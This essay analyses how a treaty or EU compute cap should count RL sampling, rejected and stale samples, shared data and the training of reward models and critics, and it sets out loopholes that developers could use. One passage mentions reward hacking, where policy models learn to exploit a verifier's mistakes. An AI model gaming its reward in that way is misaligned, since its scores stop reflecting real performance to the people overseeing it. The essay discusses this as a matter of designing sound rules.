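Some studies found much smaller benefits from generating more rollouts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 5 and 64 rollouts per question on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Using 64 rollouts improved the model more per question, but both runs ended with similar accuracy, and the run with 5 rollouts used a fraction of the operations. Its advantage was especially clear on some of the harder problems, where correct answers were rare.

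*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the effect of raising the number of rollouts per question from 1 to 64 on six combinations of model and dataset. The share of test questions that the model answered correctly on the first attempt rose modestly in all six. The smallest gain was from 0.19 to 0.23, and the largest from 0.48 to 0.65.

Cheng and colleagues also found that small groups were best at low budgets, but in their experiments small groups later stopped improving at a lower level. Differences in models and problem sets may explain the disagreement. For a cap, the weaker results mean that a developer cannot count on sampling to replace updates on every task. They provide little evidence about selection, though, because they compare the number of rollouts per question, not the share that the trainer keeps.

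Extra sampling also takes less chip time than you would expect from its operation count, because generating many rollouts at once makes better use of the chips. Xu and colleagues found that generation time per token fell 21-fold when they went from 8 to 512 rollouts per GPU. Updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU unless the software split them into smaller parts, which was much slower. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that larger batches raised generation speed by up to 2.29 times on the same hardware and cut the time needed to reach a target score by up to 29%. A developer who exchanged updates for samples would therefore use less chip time than the 2P and 6P formulas imply.

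### Recovering a whole run from its last rollouts

One argument for counting only updates is that the model learns through them. Recent experiments suggest that a model needs surprisingly few updates to learn what an RL run has found. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the rollouts from a 1,000-step RL run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the saved rollouts, both right and wrong, without using any scores.

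Training the original model on only the last batch of 4,096 rollouts, 0.1% of the total, brought it within one percentage point of the RL model on three benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, that training narrowed its gap with the RL model from 71.9 points to 0.9. In another test, the model was trained on the batches in reverse order, with one update per batch. After 100 updates, its first-attempt accuracy on a maths benchmark had risen from about 57% to 70%, close to the result of the whole RL run. If the rollouts were about equally long throughout, those updates took a tenth of the run's update compute.

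Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the compute in RL goes into finding better answers to learn from. That weakens the idea that update compute tracks what a model has gained. But the experiment doesn't show that sampling alone found those answers. The rollouts in the last batch were good because the model that generated them had already gone through 999 updates.

The method didn't work equally well everywhere. For a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, the error was 5.2 points with one batch and 0.9 points with the last 50 batches.

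This method alone cannot take a model past a cap, because the original RL run is also subject to the cap, but it could combine several legal runs in one model. Sheng and colleagues trained one model by RL on maths and another on logic puzzles, then trained a third on the last batch from each. The third model kept most of the abilities of both. Under a cap of 10²³ FLOP, a developer could do five specialist runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each and combine them in a sixth, very small run. The final model would then draw on 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP of training. A rule that included sampling would leave this gap open, because sampling the last batches takes very little compute. Closing it requires counting the training of parent models, as Casper and colleagues wanted.

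### Training without a backward pass

An updates-only cap would miss almost all of the compute in evolution strategies, which change every parameter without a backward pass.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used 30 altered copies of the model in each step. Combining the alterations into an update takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each copy, or 60P operations for a model with P parameters. If each copy answers 200 questions with 500 tokens each, the copies generate 3 million tokens, which takes 6 million × P operations. The update is then about one operation in 100,000, so under a cap that counted only updates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would count as roughly 10¹⁹.

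Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using given numbers and basic arithmetic. The method beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and at most 54.2% for GRPO. They tuned the settings separately for each RL run but used the same settings for every evolution run, which put their own method at a disadvantage.

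Countdown is one narrow task, and a method can do well on it without being useful for training a general model. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which compares evolution-trained and RL-trained models on maths benchmarks, describes earlier results as competitive with RL in many areas. Even if evolution strategies were somewhat worse than RL, a developer near an updates-only cap would have a strong reason to use them.

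If the drafters added a rule that counts forward passes only when a method has no backward pass, the cap would count the compute used to generate answers in an evolution run but not in an RL run, although the answers serve the same purpose in both. A developer could also add a few small gradient updates to an evolution run and claim that it was RL.

### The size of the experiments

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and tasks whose answers a program can check. At the 12.5% utilisation assumed in the earlier estimates, all 120,000 GPU-hours in the study by Cheng and colleagues come to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. That total, which was spread over many separate runs, is half the post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

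*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers larger models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, although a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because the same compute allowed it more training steps. This suggests that under an updates-only cap, a developer that trains on only a quarter of its samples could also use a policy model with four times as many active parameters without raising its update compute.

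The published results also give more information about speed than about the number of operations. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods, of which only 12 were reported both to make generation more efficient and to reduce the rollouts needed for learning. Xu and colleagues compared accuracy at equal training times, so their results do not directly show how many extra samples would replace a given amount of update compute.

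Large laboratories might be able to replace more updates than these experiments suggest. Cheng and colleagues found that larger problem sets supported larger groups, and a laboratory can use far more than 6,000 problems. Its tasks may also take an agent many hours, with success much rarer than in school maths, so a lot of sampling could be worthwhile to find a few good rollouts. But the gains could also level off early, as they did on the hard problems.

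Developers have also had no reason to save update compute for its own sake. Xu and colleagues recommend discarding half to three quarters of the rollouts because that balances speed and accuracy well on their hardware. A developer under an updates-only cap might accept much slower training. If it discarded 99% of the samples in the example above, it could generate about 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens before the updates reached the 10²³ FLOP cap. Sampling would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33 times the cap. At 5% utilisation, that would take about 19 million Nvidia H100 hours, or eight days on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

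## Which generated samples should count?

Suppose the drafters also count sampling, at 2P operations per token for a model with P active parameters, to close the gap left by an updates-only cap. Most rollouts in an RL run are easy to classify under this rule because the policy model generated them and was then trained on them. Samples are harder to classify if the trainer never used them or if they came from outside the run.

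### Samples that depend on the model

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for doubtful cases. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's views. Under the test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Other computation doesn't count, because a developer could reuse its results to train a different model.

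One of their examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, because the program searched through many possible continuations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Generation therefore used more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count all of it, because the positions reflected the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program. A language model's RL rollouts would count for the same reason.

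The test gives a different result for Tülu 405B, a language model that the research institute AllenAI improved by preference tuning. Tülu and several outside models answered a set of prompts, another model graded the answers, and AllenAI trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse ones. Erben and colleagues class all the answers as reusable data, including Tülu's own, so generating them doesn't count. Apart from the training step, they count only the forward passes that recorded the original model's probabilities for the answers, because those probabilities aren't useful for training another model.

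A developer could exploit this difference by freezing the model, generating a trillion tokens, training on the best of them, and repeating the cycle a few times, instead of updating the model after every batch. Each cycle would look like Tülu's preference tuning, so the compute used for generation might not count. Sheng and colleagues also recovered most of an RL run's gains by training a fresh copy of the original model on the last batch, so RL rollouts are more reusable than the test assumes.

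The safer test for a cap is whether the developer generated the samples to train a model. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation, although their own test would exclude most of it.

They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. If RL uses 40% of a model's training compute and sampling uses a quarter of that, sampling is 10% of the total and falls within the allowance. Erben and colleagues defend the allowance on the grounds that compute thresholds increase by factors of ten, but a cap that makes a run illegal needs a smaller margin.

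### Samples rejected by a filter

The European Commission would count rejected samples, and gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and each sample is 1,000 tokens long, generating all 100 takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and training on the 10 takes 6 × 10¹⁵. A developer that counted generation only for the 10 it kept would get a total of 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the 2.6 × 10¹⁶ that the chips performed.

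The reason to count rejected samples is that the developer needs them to find the good ones. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that this selection helps the model learn.

The reason not to count rejected samples is that their number varies so much. Erben and colleagues compare a developer that keeps the best of 10 responses with one that keeps the best of 100. The second uses ten times as much compute for each response it keeps. They conclude that there can be no consistent figure for compute per sample. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has only the finished dataset. But a developer that records tokens as it generates them doesn't need such a figure, because its log includes the rejected samples.

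A workable rule would count every token when the model generates it, regardless of what happens to it afterwards. It should not exempt samples that the developer rejected for harmless reasons, such as a crashed test environment, because inspectors would then have to check the reason for every rejection.

### Microsoft's objection

Some in the industry wanted the Commission not to count compute for synthetic data at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a short paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register, argues that there is "no direct connection" between the compute used to generate synthetic data and the data in the final mixture for a large pre-training run, because a whole generated dataset is unlikely to end up in that mixture. It also argues that isolating the compute behind the generated portions of a dataset is "technically infeasible".

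The paper names no author, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists it as a submission from Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary. The company sent the three-page paper to Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy on 23 June 2025. The European Commission kept the requirement in its final guidelines, published on 18 July.

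The Commission's 100-sample example answers both of Microsoft's arguments, though it may not have been written in response to them. First, it treats generating the unused samples as part of the process of finding the used ones, so that compute is connected to the final data even if most of the samples never reach it. Second, it counts the whole batch, so developers don't need to isolate the compute for the samples they keep.

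The objection is more convincing for pre-training data than for RL. Pre-training data can come from many projects over several years, and some of it may be human text that a model has rewritten. The developer may no longer know which model produced which page. Erben and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data, let alone which model generated it. In RL, a known model generates the rollouts during the run, and the training software can log the number of tokens.

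Microsoft's paper also weakens its second argument. It recommends compute as the most practical measure for now, partly because providers already have to track it for other purposes, such as calculating energy use. It also asks the Commission to accept robust estimates. This would solve much of the problem with old datasets, because a developer could estimate the number of generated tokens from the dataset's size and a typical rejection rate.

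### Samples that are too old

In asynchronous RL, where generation and training run independently, some rollouts go to waste because they reach the trainer too late. Dong, Goel and Yu of Applied Compute, which trains models with RL, define a rollout's staleness as the number of model versions between its first token and its use in training (*Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, 2026).

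Finished rollouts wait in a queue, and Dong and colleagues describe two ways to keep them from becoming too stale. Queue-max discards rollouts above a maximum staleness, and queue-drop discards the oldest groups when the queue is full.

How many rollouts the software drops depends mainly on ρ, the speed of generation divided by the speed of training, both in tokens per second. If ρ is below 1, the trainer empties the queue at every step and mean staleness is approximately

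staleness = (C × M ÷ B) + ρ,

where C is the number of rollouts in progress at once, B is the number used for each update, and M is the average length of the longest rollout in a group divided by the average length of all rollouts. In one of their runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, C was 120, B was 240, M was 1.42 and ρ was 0.63. The formula gives 0.71 + 0.63 = 1.34 versions, and the measured value was 1.26.

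If ρ is above 1, generation outpaces training and the queue fills up. The trainer can use only 1/ρ of the tokens, so the software drops the remaining 1 − 1/ρ. Dong and colleagues measured two values above 1, 1.07 and 1.14, at which the software would drop about 7% and 12% of the tokens. Generating those tokens would take about 2% and 3% of the run's operations, counting updates at 6P per token. At ρ = 2, the software would drop half the tokens, and generating them would take 20% of the operations.

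One could reasonably argue for leaving these samples out, since they change no parameters. If the software drops them without using their scores, the developer also gains nothing from selection, and it generated them only to keep its chips busy.

But staleness depends on the developer's own settings, and an exemption would be easy to abuse. Zhou and colleagues accepted rollouts up to 32 versions old, while rollouts in the runs above were on average 1.3 to 3.6 versions old when the trainer used them. A developer could generate samples ten times as fast as it trains on them, send the most useful rollouts to the trainer first, and leave the rest in the queue until they were too old. In the earlier example of a run that trains on a tenth of its samples, exempting stale samples would lower the count from 2.6 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is under a cap of 10²³. Even an age limit set in good faith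 selects to some extent, because queue-max favours shorter rollouts.

A workable rule would therefore count stale samples like any others. This would place little burden on careful developers. Dong and colleagues already recommend running with ρ below 1 because it usually balances speed and staleness better, and almost nothing is dropped at that setting.

### Failed and abandoned runs

The Commission exempts experiments whose only result was that the developers learned something. Erben and colleagues would also ignore discarded branches, which they regard as contributing to the field in general. Casper and colleagues disagree because developers sometimes train several models with different settings and release the best one. They would count all of them.

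Their example resembles the Commission's 100 samples, but with whole runs instead of samples. If a developer starts ten RL runs from the same base model, each using 9 × 10²² FLOP, and releases the best result, every run is under a cap of 10²³ FLOP, but the developer has used 9 × 10²³ FLOP in total. It is unclear how much the developer would gain from choosing the best run, because the selection experiments described earlier tested choosing between rollouts, not runs.

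Counting all experiments would include too much. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, adding all other research compute could make the final model's total four to ten times as high, measured by spending, and much of that research would have had little to do with the model.

A middle course would be to count an abandoned run in two cases. The first is when the final model contains the run's parameters or learned from its samples, for example when a developer trains the next attempt on rollouts saved from a failed run. The second is when the run started from the same checkpoint as the released model and competed with it for release. The advance reports in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make the second case easier to check, because inspectors would have a list of the larger candidates before anyone knew which would succeed.

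### Samples from other models and other companies

Erben and colleagues identify three uses of compute behind synthetic data: training the model that generates it, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Data written by people involves only the last. Counting the second and third is easy to justify. If they didn't count, a developer could keep sampling compute outside the cap by having a slightly different model generate the rollouts, or by paying another company to do it.

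Counting the generator's own training is harder. Even if its training compute were known exactly, Erben and colleagues argue, nobody could reliably work out how much of it improved the data. Also, if all of it counted, a developer might sell the outputs of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP to thousands of customers, and any customer who trained on a single output would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. But leaving the generator's training out keeps the distillation gap open, which is why Casper and colleagues would count teacher models.

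Erben and colleagues' test also depends on the form of the teacher's output. They count the teacher's compute if it provides soft labels, which are its probabilities for the possible next tokens, but not if it provides ordinary generated text, which they treat as reusable data. A cap should count the compute in both cases, because the teacher needs about 2P operations per token either way.

Buyers of samples often don't know the size of the model or how many samples the seller rejected. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Erben and colleagues mention, used 17 models, and the compute behind many of them is unknown. A trillion tokens bought from a model with somewhere between 50 and 500 billion active parameters took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP to generate.

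Casper and colleagues would count purchased samples and allow estimates based on the market price of compute. If a developer pays $1 million for samples and an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour, the money would cover at most 500,000 GPU-hours. That is about 9 × 10²² FLOP at 5% utilisation and 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at 20%, so you can't tell from price alone whether the purchase stays under a limit of 10²³ FLOP.

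A seller of training data knows the model's size and the number of tokens generated, including rejected ones. A workable rule would require sellers to declare the operations used and buyers to add them to their own totals. If a seller is outside the agreement, the buyer would have to use a high estimate. Casper and colleagues also want a separate limit on cost, which would help because an invoice is easier to audit than another company's chips.

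### Publicly available generated data

Anyone can download public data, so a cap can do little to keep it from a particular developer. Casper and colleagues describe open resources as a floor of capability that everyone can reach effortlessly, and add that the compute used to produce them is often impossible to trace. The Commission likewise exempts publicly accessible synthetic data.

A developer could publish its own rollouts and then train on them as public data. Casper and colleagues guard against this with a six-month rule for a developer's own releases. Their definition of a developer includes companies in a formal partnership, so a partner couldn't publish the data on its behalf. Two laboratories without a formal partnership could still publish rollouts for each other to use, but every competitor could use them too.

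Six months is a short time in RL, because a developer could publish rollouts from one model and use them half a year later to train the next. A rule for a cap could drop the time limit and exempt only data that neither the developer nor its partners generated. The developer would know where its own data came from, which would avoid the problem of tracing old datasets.

### Conversations with users

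Companies that run chatbots can train models on their customers' conversations. The chatbot's replies are generated samples, but the company produced them to answer customers. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Erben and colleagues discuss this case.

Applying the 100-sample rule here would produce unreasonably high totals. Suppose a product based on the earlier model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens a month, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer selects one conversation in a thousand for training, generating those conversations took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and one round of updates on them takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Counting the unselected conversations as rejected samples would make the total more than 200 times as high, and a popular product could exceed the cap in a few days.

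Exempting all conversations would also be a mistake, because a developer near its cap could offer a free product partly to collect rollouts. Some of the text a product generates is meant for training from the start. If the product writes two answers so that the user can pick the better one, the user needed only one, and the other was generated to collect training data.

A workable rule could count the conversations that the developer trains on and any answers that the product generated for training rather than for the customer. If the developer takes only the users' questions and has the policy model answer them again, the new answers are ordinary rollouts and count in full. But a developer could train on only the best thousandth of a large stream of conversations, and the rule wouldn't count the other 99.9%, even though generating them made that selection possible. This gap is smaller if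 customers ask mostly easy questions. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a real product from one that exists mainly to produce training data.

### Samples that train several models

A developer can use the same samples more than once. Within one run, generating the samples counts once, and each training pass over them counts separately. Counting is harder when the samples train several models, because including the generation in every model's total makes the combined figure higher than the compute the chips performed.

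Suppose that generating a set of samples took 6 × 10²² FLOP and that three models each used another 5 × 10²² FLOP for updates, for a total of 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares three ways to assign the generation compute under a cap of 10²³ FLOP per model.

| Method | Count for each model (FLOP) | Sum (FLOP) | Models over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount for every model | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | All three |
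| Equal shares | 7 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²³ | None |
| Full amount for the first model only | 1.1 × 10²³, then 5 × 10²² for each of the others | 2.1 × 10²³ | The first |

The methods that avoid double counting are easy to game. If the generation compute is split equally among the models trained on the samples, a developer can train a few extra models to reduce each one's share. If it counts only toward the first model, the developer can start with a tiny model, which would stay well under the cap, and then train larger models on the same samples without the generation counting toward them. Splitting it in proportion to each model's update compute assigns little of it to a tiny model, but a developer that trains two equally large models would still halve the amount that counts toward each.

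A cap on individual models should count the full compute used to generate a shared sample toward each model trained on it, because a model learns no less from a sample when other models also learn from it. The Commission already treats base models this way, counting all of a base model's compute in the cumulative total for every model built on it.

Double counting is an error only when someone adds up compute across models, for instance to compare a company's total with the capacity of its chips or to enforce a national limit. Records can prevent this by listing each set of samples once, with the models that used it. Casper and colleagues already want an itemised report, and each set could be one item in it.

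When a developer merges several models into one, Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once and adding the compute unique to each merged model. Treating shared samples the same way gives 6 × 10²² + 3 × 5 × 10²² = 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP for a merger of the three models in the table, which equals the compute the chips performed.

For models that a developer combines as blocks of a mixture of experts, however, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model's compute. They acknowledge that developers could hide operations this way but saw no evidence that anyone did. Under that rule, the three models would count as 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and five specialist models of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would count as 9 × 10²² FLOP and fall under the cap. If the five share no training, the rule for merged models would count them as 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap should use the rule for merged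 models for both kinds of combination.

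## Should training the reward models and verifiers count?

A developer must score generated samples before training on them, and some scorers need training of their own. The European Commission lets providers leave that training out of the cumulative count. The omitted compute is very small for a reward model that learns from human preferences, is about a third of the run's operations for a critic as large as the policy model, and can exceed the compute for the policy model's own training when the scorer writes out its reasoning.

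### Reward models

To make a reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which answer people preferred. The software scores both answers and changes the parameters to reduce

loss = −log(1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))),

where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ the score of the other. The loss shrinks as r₁ rises above r₂.

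Training takes the usual 6P operations per token, where P is the number of active parameters. Training a reward model with 100 billion active parameters for three passes over 100,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers would take 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The earlier example run, which generates 1 trillion tokens and trains on all of them once, takes more than 2,000 times as much.

Some developers train no scorers. Thomson Reuters used prompted judge models and program checks. Its RL algorithm, GSPO, compares the rollouts in a group, as GRPO does, and needs no critic. The exemption therefore did not reduce its published total.

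### What a critic adds

A critic learns during the RL run from the policy model's own rollouts. After a rollout ends, an update moves the critic's predictions closer to the actual score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal critic predicts the probability that the attempt will succeed (Li, Li et al., 2026, *Unlocking the Critic*).

The critic is often as large as the policy model, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). When the two are the same size, Li and colleagues count 16P operations per token after generation. Updating the critic and updating the policy model take 6P each, and the remaining 4P are presumably one forward pass through each model. In their measurements, the critic's update took 151 seconds and the policy model's took 160.

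The table gives the operations per generated token if the trainer uses every token once.

| Operation | GRPO | PPO, critic as large as the policy model | PPO, critic a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2P | 2P | 2P |
| Recomputing the tokens' probabilities | 2P | 2P | 2P |
| Policy model's update | 6P | 6P | 6P |
| Critic's predictions | – | 2P | 0.2P |
| Critic's update | – | 6P | 0.6P |
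| Total | 10P | 18P | 10.8P |
| Omitted if critic training is exempt | 0 | 6P (33%) | 0.6P (6%) |

A critic the same size as the policy model doubles the update operations from 6P to 12P per token, so the exemption omits half of the update compute and a third of the whole run's compute. A run of 1 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter policy model would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, of which 1.2 × 10²⁴ would count toward the cap.

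A smaller critic may work equally well. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one 8-billion-parameter policy model. The critics' errors were very similar at every size, though they varied a lot between repeated runs. The smallest critic would account for only 7% of the update operations in a run with that policy model.

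### PPO and GRPO under the exemption

*What Broke & Why* says that GRPO frees close to half of the run's memory by dropping the critic, and that the developer was already generating the additional rollouts GRPO compares. But the *Technical Survey* says developers have to compensate for the missing critic with larger groups, typically 64 rollouts or more per question, so the method saves memory but requires more sampling.

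*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports results on this trade. For agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With large budgets the order reversed, and at a batch size of 2,048 GRPO matched two versions of PPO with 18 to 29% less compute.

Exempting the critic's training distorts the choice between PPO and GRPO. By the counts in the table, PPO performs fewer operations than GRPO only if it needs less than 56% as many tokens (10P ÷ 18P). With the exemption, PPO has the lower official count if it needs less than 83% as many (10P ÷ 12P). Between 56% and 83%, PPO performs more operations than GRPO but has the lower official count.

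Suppose a GRPO run with a 100-billion-parameter model generates 10¹¹ tokens, which takes 10²³ FLOP. A PPO run that reaches the same result with 70% of the tokens performs 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP but would count as only 8.4 × 10²². A cap slightly below 10²³ FLOP would allow the PPO run but not the GRPO run.

This gap is limited, however. A developer with a critic of equal size could perform at most 1.5 times as many operations as the cap allows. A larger critic would raise that multiple, but the results of Shan and colleagues suggest that it would not make better predictions.

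### Scorers with RL runs of their own

Scorers that reason in text don't have this limit, because more training and a larger model can improve them. Shan and colleagues built critics that read a partial answer, write an assessment, and rate the chance of success from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. These critics improved more reliably with size than ordinary critics did.

The critic first learns the format from assessments written by GPT-5. It then goes through RL on a separate set of problems, with rewards based on how the attempts actually ended, before training alongside the policy model. Shan and colleagues put the compute for running and training this critic at about 2.8 times that of GRPO, and the initial preparation at 14 to 16% of the total.

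The exemption for training is hard to apply to a critic that is updated on the same assessments it uses to score the policy model's rollouts. Generating those assessments is part of both running the critic, which probably counts toward the cap, and training it, which doesn't. A provider could classify all of that compute as training and leave it out of its total.

Developers also train verifiers by RL. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), the verifier receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the truth and −1 if it doesn't. A trained verifier based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model picked one of 128 answers to each question in a set of competition maths problems. Its picks were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary reasoning model of the same size.

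Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a longer chain, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a model that writes mathematical proofs:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The developers trained a verifier by RL to predict these scores. If the true score was s and the verifier gave s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as the answer had the right format.
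3. A verifier could get the score right while inventing errors, so they trained a meta-verifier, again by RL, to check whether the errors were real. Its score then became part of the verifier's reward.
4. They trained the proof generator by RL, with the verifier as its reward model.

In later rounds, the developers produced labels for further training by running the verifier repeatedly on new proofs and using meta-verification to confirm the errors it found. The last two rounds used no human labels.

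For illustration, if the RL runs for the verifier, the meta-verifier and the generator were equally large, two thirds of their compute would go into training scorers. Counting only the generator's own run might then include just a third of the total.

### Reasons to exempt scorers

The simplest argument for the exemption is that the scorer's parameters are not in the final model. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches on similar grounds, and the argument fits an ordinary reward model well. It doesn't fit DeepSeekMath-V2, because Shao and colleagues initialized its proof generator with the verifier's parameters. In that case, the European Commission's rule on inherited parameters should take precedence over its exemption, because training the verifier was also an earlier stage of training the generator.

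A second argument is that many scorers are small. The verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) has 1.5 billion parameters. *VerIF* (2025) replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge model with a 7-billion-parameter one trained on data from the larger model, with similar results. But the policy models in these experiments are small too. Those in the first study have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the smallest are the same size as their verifier.

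In the *VerIF* example, the large judge took about 180 seconds per batch on eight GPUs, while the small one took 120 seconds on a single GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time. If a cap counts running a scorer but not training it, a developer near the cap has a reason to put a lot of compute into training a small scorer.

The safety argument is stronger, because policy models can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with two verifiers, one of which agreed with a panel of reference models in 76 to 82% of cases and the other in 92%. With the better verifier, the scores used in training stayed close to the panel's scores throughout. If training a scorer counted toward the cap, a developer might save compute by using a worse one. But both verifiers in that study were existing models, so a developer can also get a good scorer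 without training one.

### What the policy model gains from a scorer's training

The main argument for counting this training is that the compute used to train a scorer improves the policy model. Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They ran ordinary PPO on maths problems for 800 steps, which gave the critic about 560,000 program-checked rollouts. Obtaining the critic took 901 GPU-hours. They then froze it and used its predictions as the only reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model.

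To do this, they converted the critic's prediction for each finished rollout into a 0 or a 1. On a sample of 512 rollouts, these labels agreed with the program check 93.4% of the time. A policy model trained this way, with no correct answers supplied, performed as well as one trained by PPO with the program check. In a second comparison, with shorter answers, the method did better than PPO while using 19% fewer GPU-hours. Knowledge from the checked rollouts had evidently reached the policy model through the critic.

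This result has limits. The policy model came from step 700 of the same PPO run, so it had already learned a great deal before the frozen critic took over. When Li and colleagues used the critic's raw prediction instead of a 0 or 1, the model stopped reasoning because the critic gave lower scores to longer answers.

Even so, the experiment shows how a developer could misuse an exemption. It could do a very large PPO run, discard the policy model and keep the critic. Since the critic needed the whole run, the developer could claim that the whole run, including the sampling and the policy updates, counted as training an auxiliary model. It could then use the critic to train a new policy model under the cap.

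### Comparison with distillation

The European Commission also exempts the training of parent models in distillation. Casper and colleagues would count it, and their principle of counting all of a project's compute would cover reward models and verifiers too.

Parent models and scorers both improve a model without giving it their parameters, so it would be odd to count one and exempt the other without a reason. One possible reason is that a parent provides complete answers, while a reward model provides one number per rollout and the policy model has to find good answers itself through sampling. That sampling counts toward the cap, so the cap already includes much of the compute used to learn from a reward model. The case for counting parents is therefore somewhat stronger than the case for counting reward models, but the difference is smaller for critics, which provide a number for every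 token.

A parent is also usually a product in its own right, whose developer has to keep its training under the cap, while scorers often stay inside the company. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still limit each scorer's training, but not the scorers' combined training. A developer could train five scorers with 9 × 10²² FLOP each and use all of them in one RL run, adding 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP that would not appear in the policy model's total.

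### Counting scorers trained for one run

One compromise is to count scorers that the developer trained for a particular run and exempt the rest. This clearly covers critics, because a critic predicts how a particular policy model will do. Shan and colleagues found that even GPT-5 was poor at this without enough information about the model. Critics are easy to count because the trainer already logs the tokens they process.

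If a verifier is trained by RL, the rule would have to cover its sampling as well as its updates. Otherwise the problems of an updates-only cap would recur in the verifier's training.

A cap also needs a rule for counting the scorer's base model, because reward models often start as copies of the same base model as the policy model. Suppose training the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tuning the reward model took 10²², and the policy model's RL run took 10²³. Adding the two models' cumulative totals would count the base model twice and give 6.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting it once gives 3.11 × 10²⁴, the amount of compute actually performed.

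The compromise fails if a developer can get around it by using the scorer in a second, very small run, so the rule needs a way to handle reused scorers.

### Dividing the cost of a reused scorer

Suppose a developer trains a verifier with 4 × 10²² FLOP and uses it to train four policy models, each of which takes another 7 × 10²² FLOP. The cap is 10²³ FLOP per model.

Equal shares would add 10²² to each model, for a total of 8 × 10²², and all four would be legal. But when the first model is finished, the verifier has been used for only that model, whose total is therefore 1.1 × 10²³, over the cap. Whether the model is legal would depend on later runs. As with shared samples, a developer could also train a few trivial models to shrink each share.

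Dividing the verifier's training compute among models by the number of tokens it scores for each makes evasion harder, because a trivial model with few scored tokens is assigned little of that compute. A developer could still do it. Suppose the verifier has 100 billion active parameters and the first policy model generated 7 × 10¹⁰ tokens. To move half of the verifier's training compute elsewhere, the developer would have to score another 7 × 10¹⁰ tokens from a small model. With one forward pass per token, that takes 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. The scoring would use the developer's chip time but count toward the small model, and the policy model's total would fall by 2 × 10²² FLOP.

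Adding the full 4 × 10²² to every model puts all four over the cap. Shared samples are treated the same way for the same reason, though counting the full amount each time may seem harsh when the developer trained the verifier only once.

Counting a scorer's full training compute toward every model that uses it also does little harm where reuse is most common. The reward model in the first example took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or 0.4% of the cap, so dividing that among several models would hardly matter. Dividing makes a noticeable difference only for scorers that take a lot of compute to train, and those are the ones a developer could use to move compute outside the cap. A workable rule would count the full amount toward each model but let developers ignore scorers whose combined training compute is less than, say, 5% of the run's. The limit has to apply to the combined total, or a developer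 could split one large scorer into many small ones.

### Exempting public scorers

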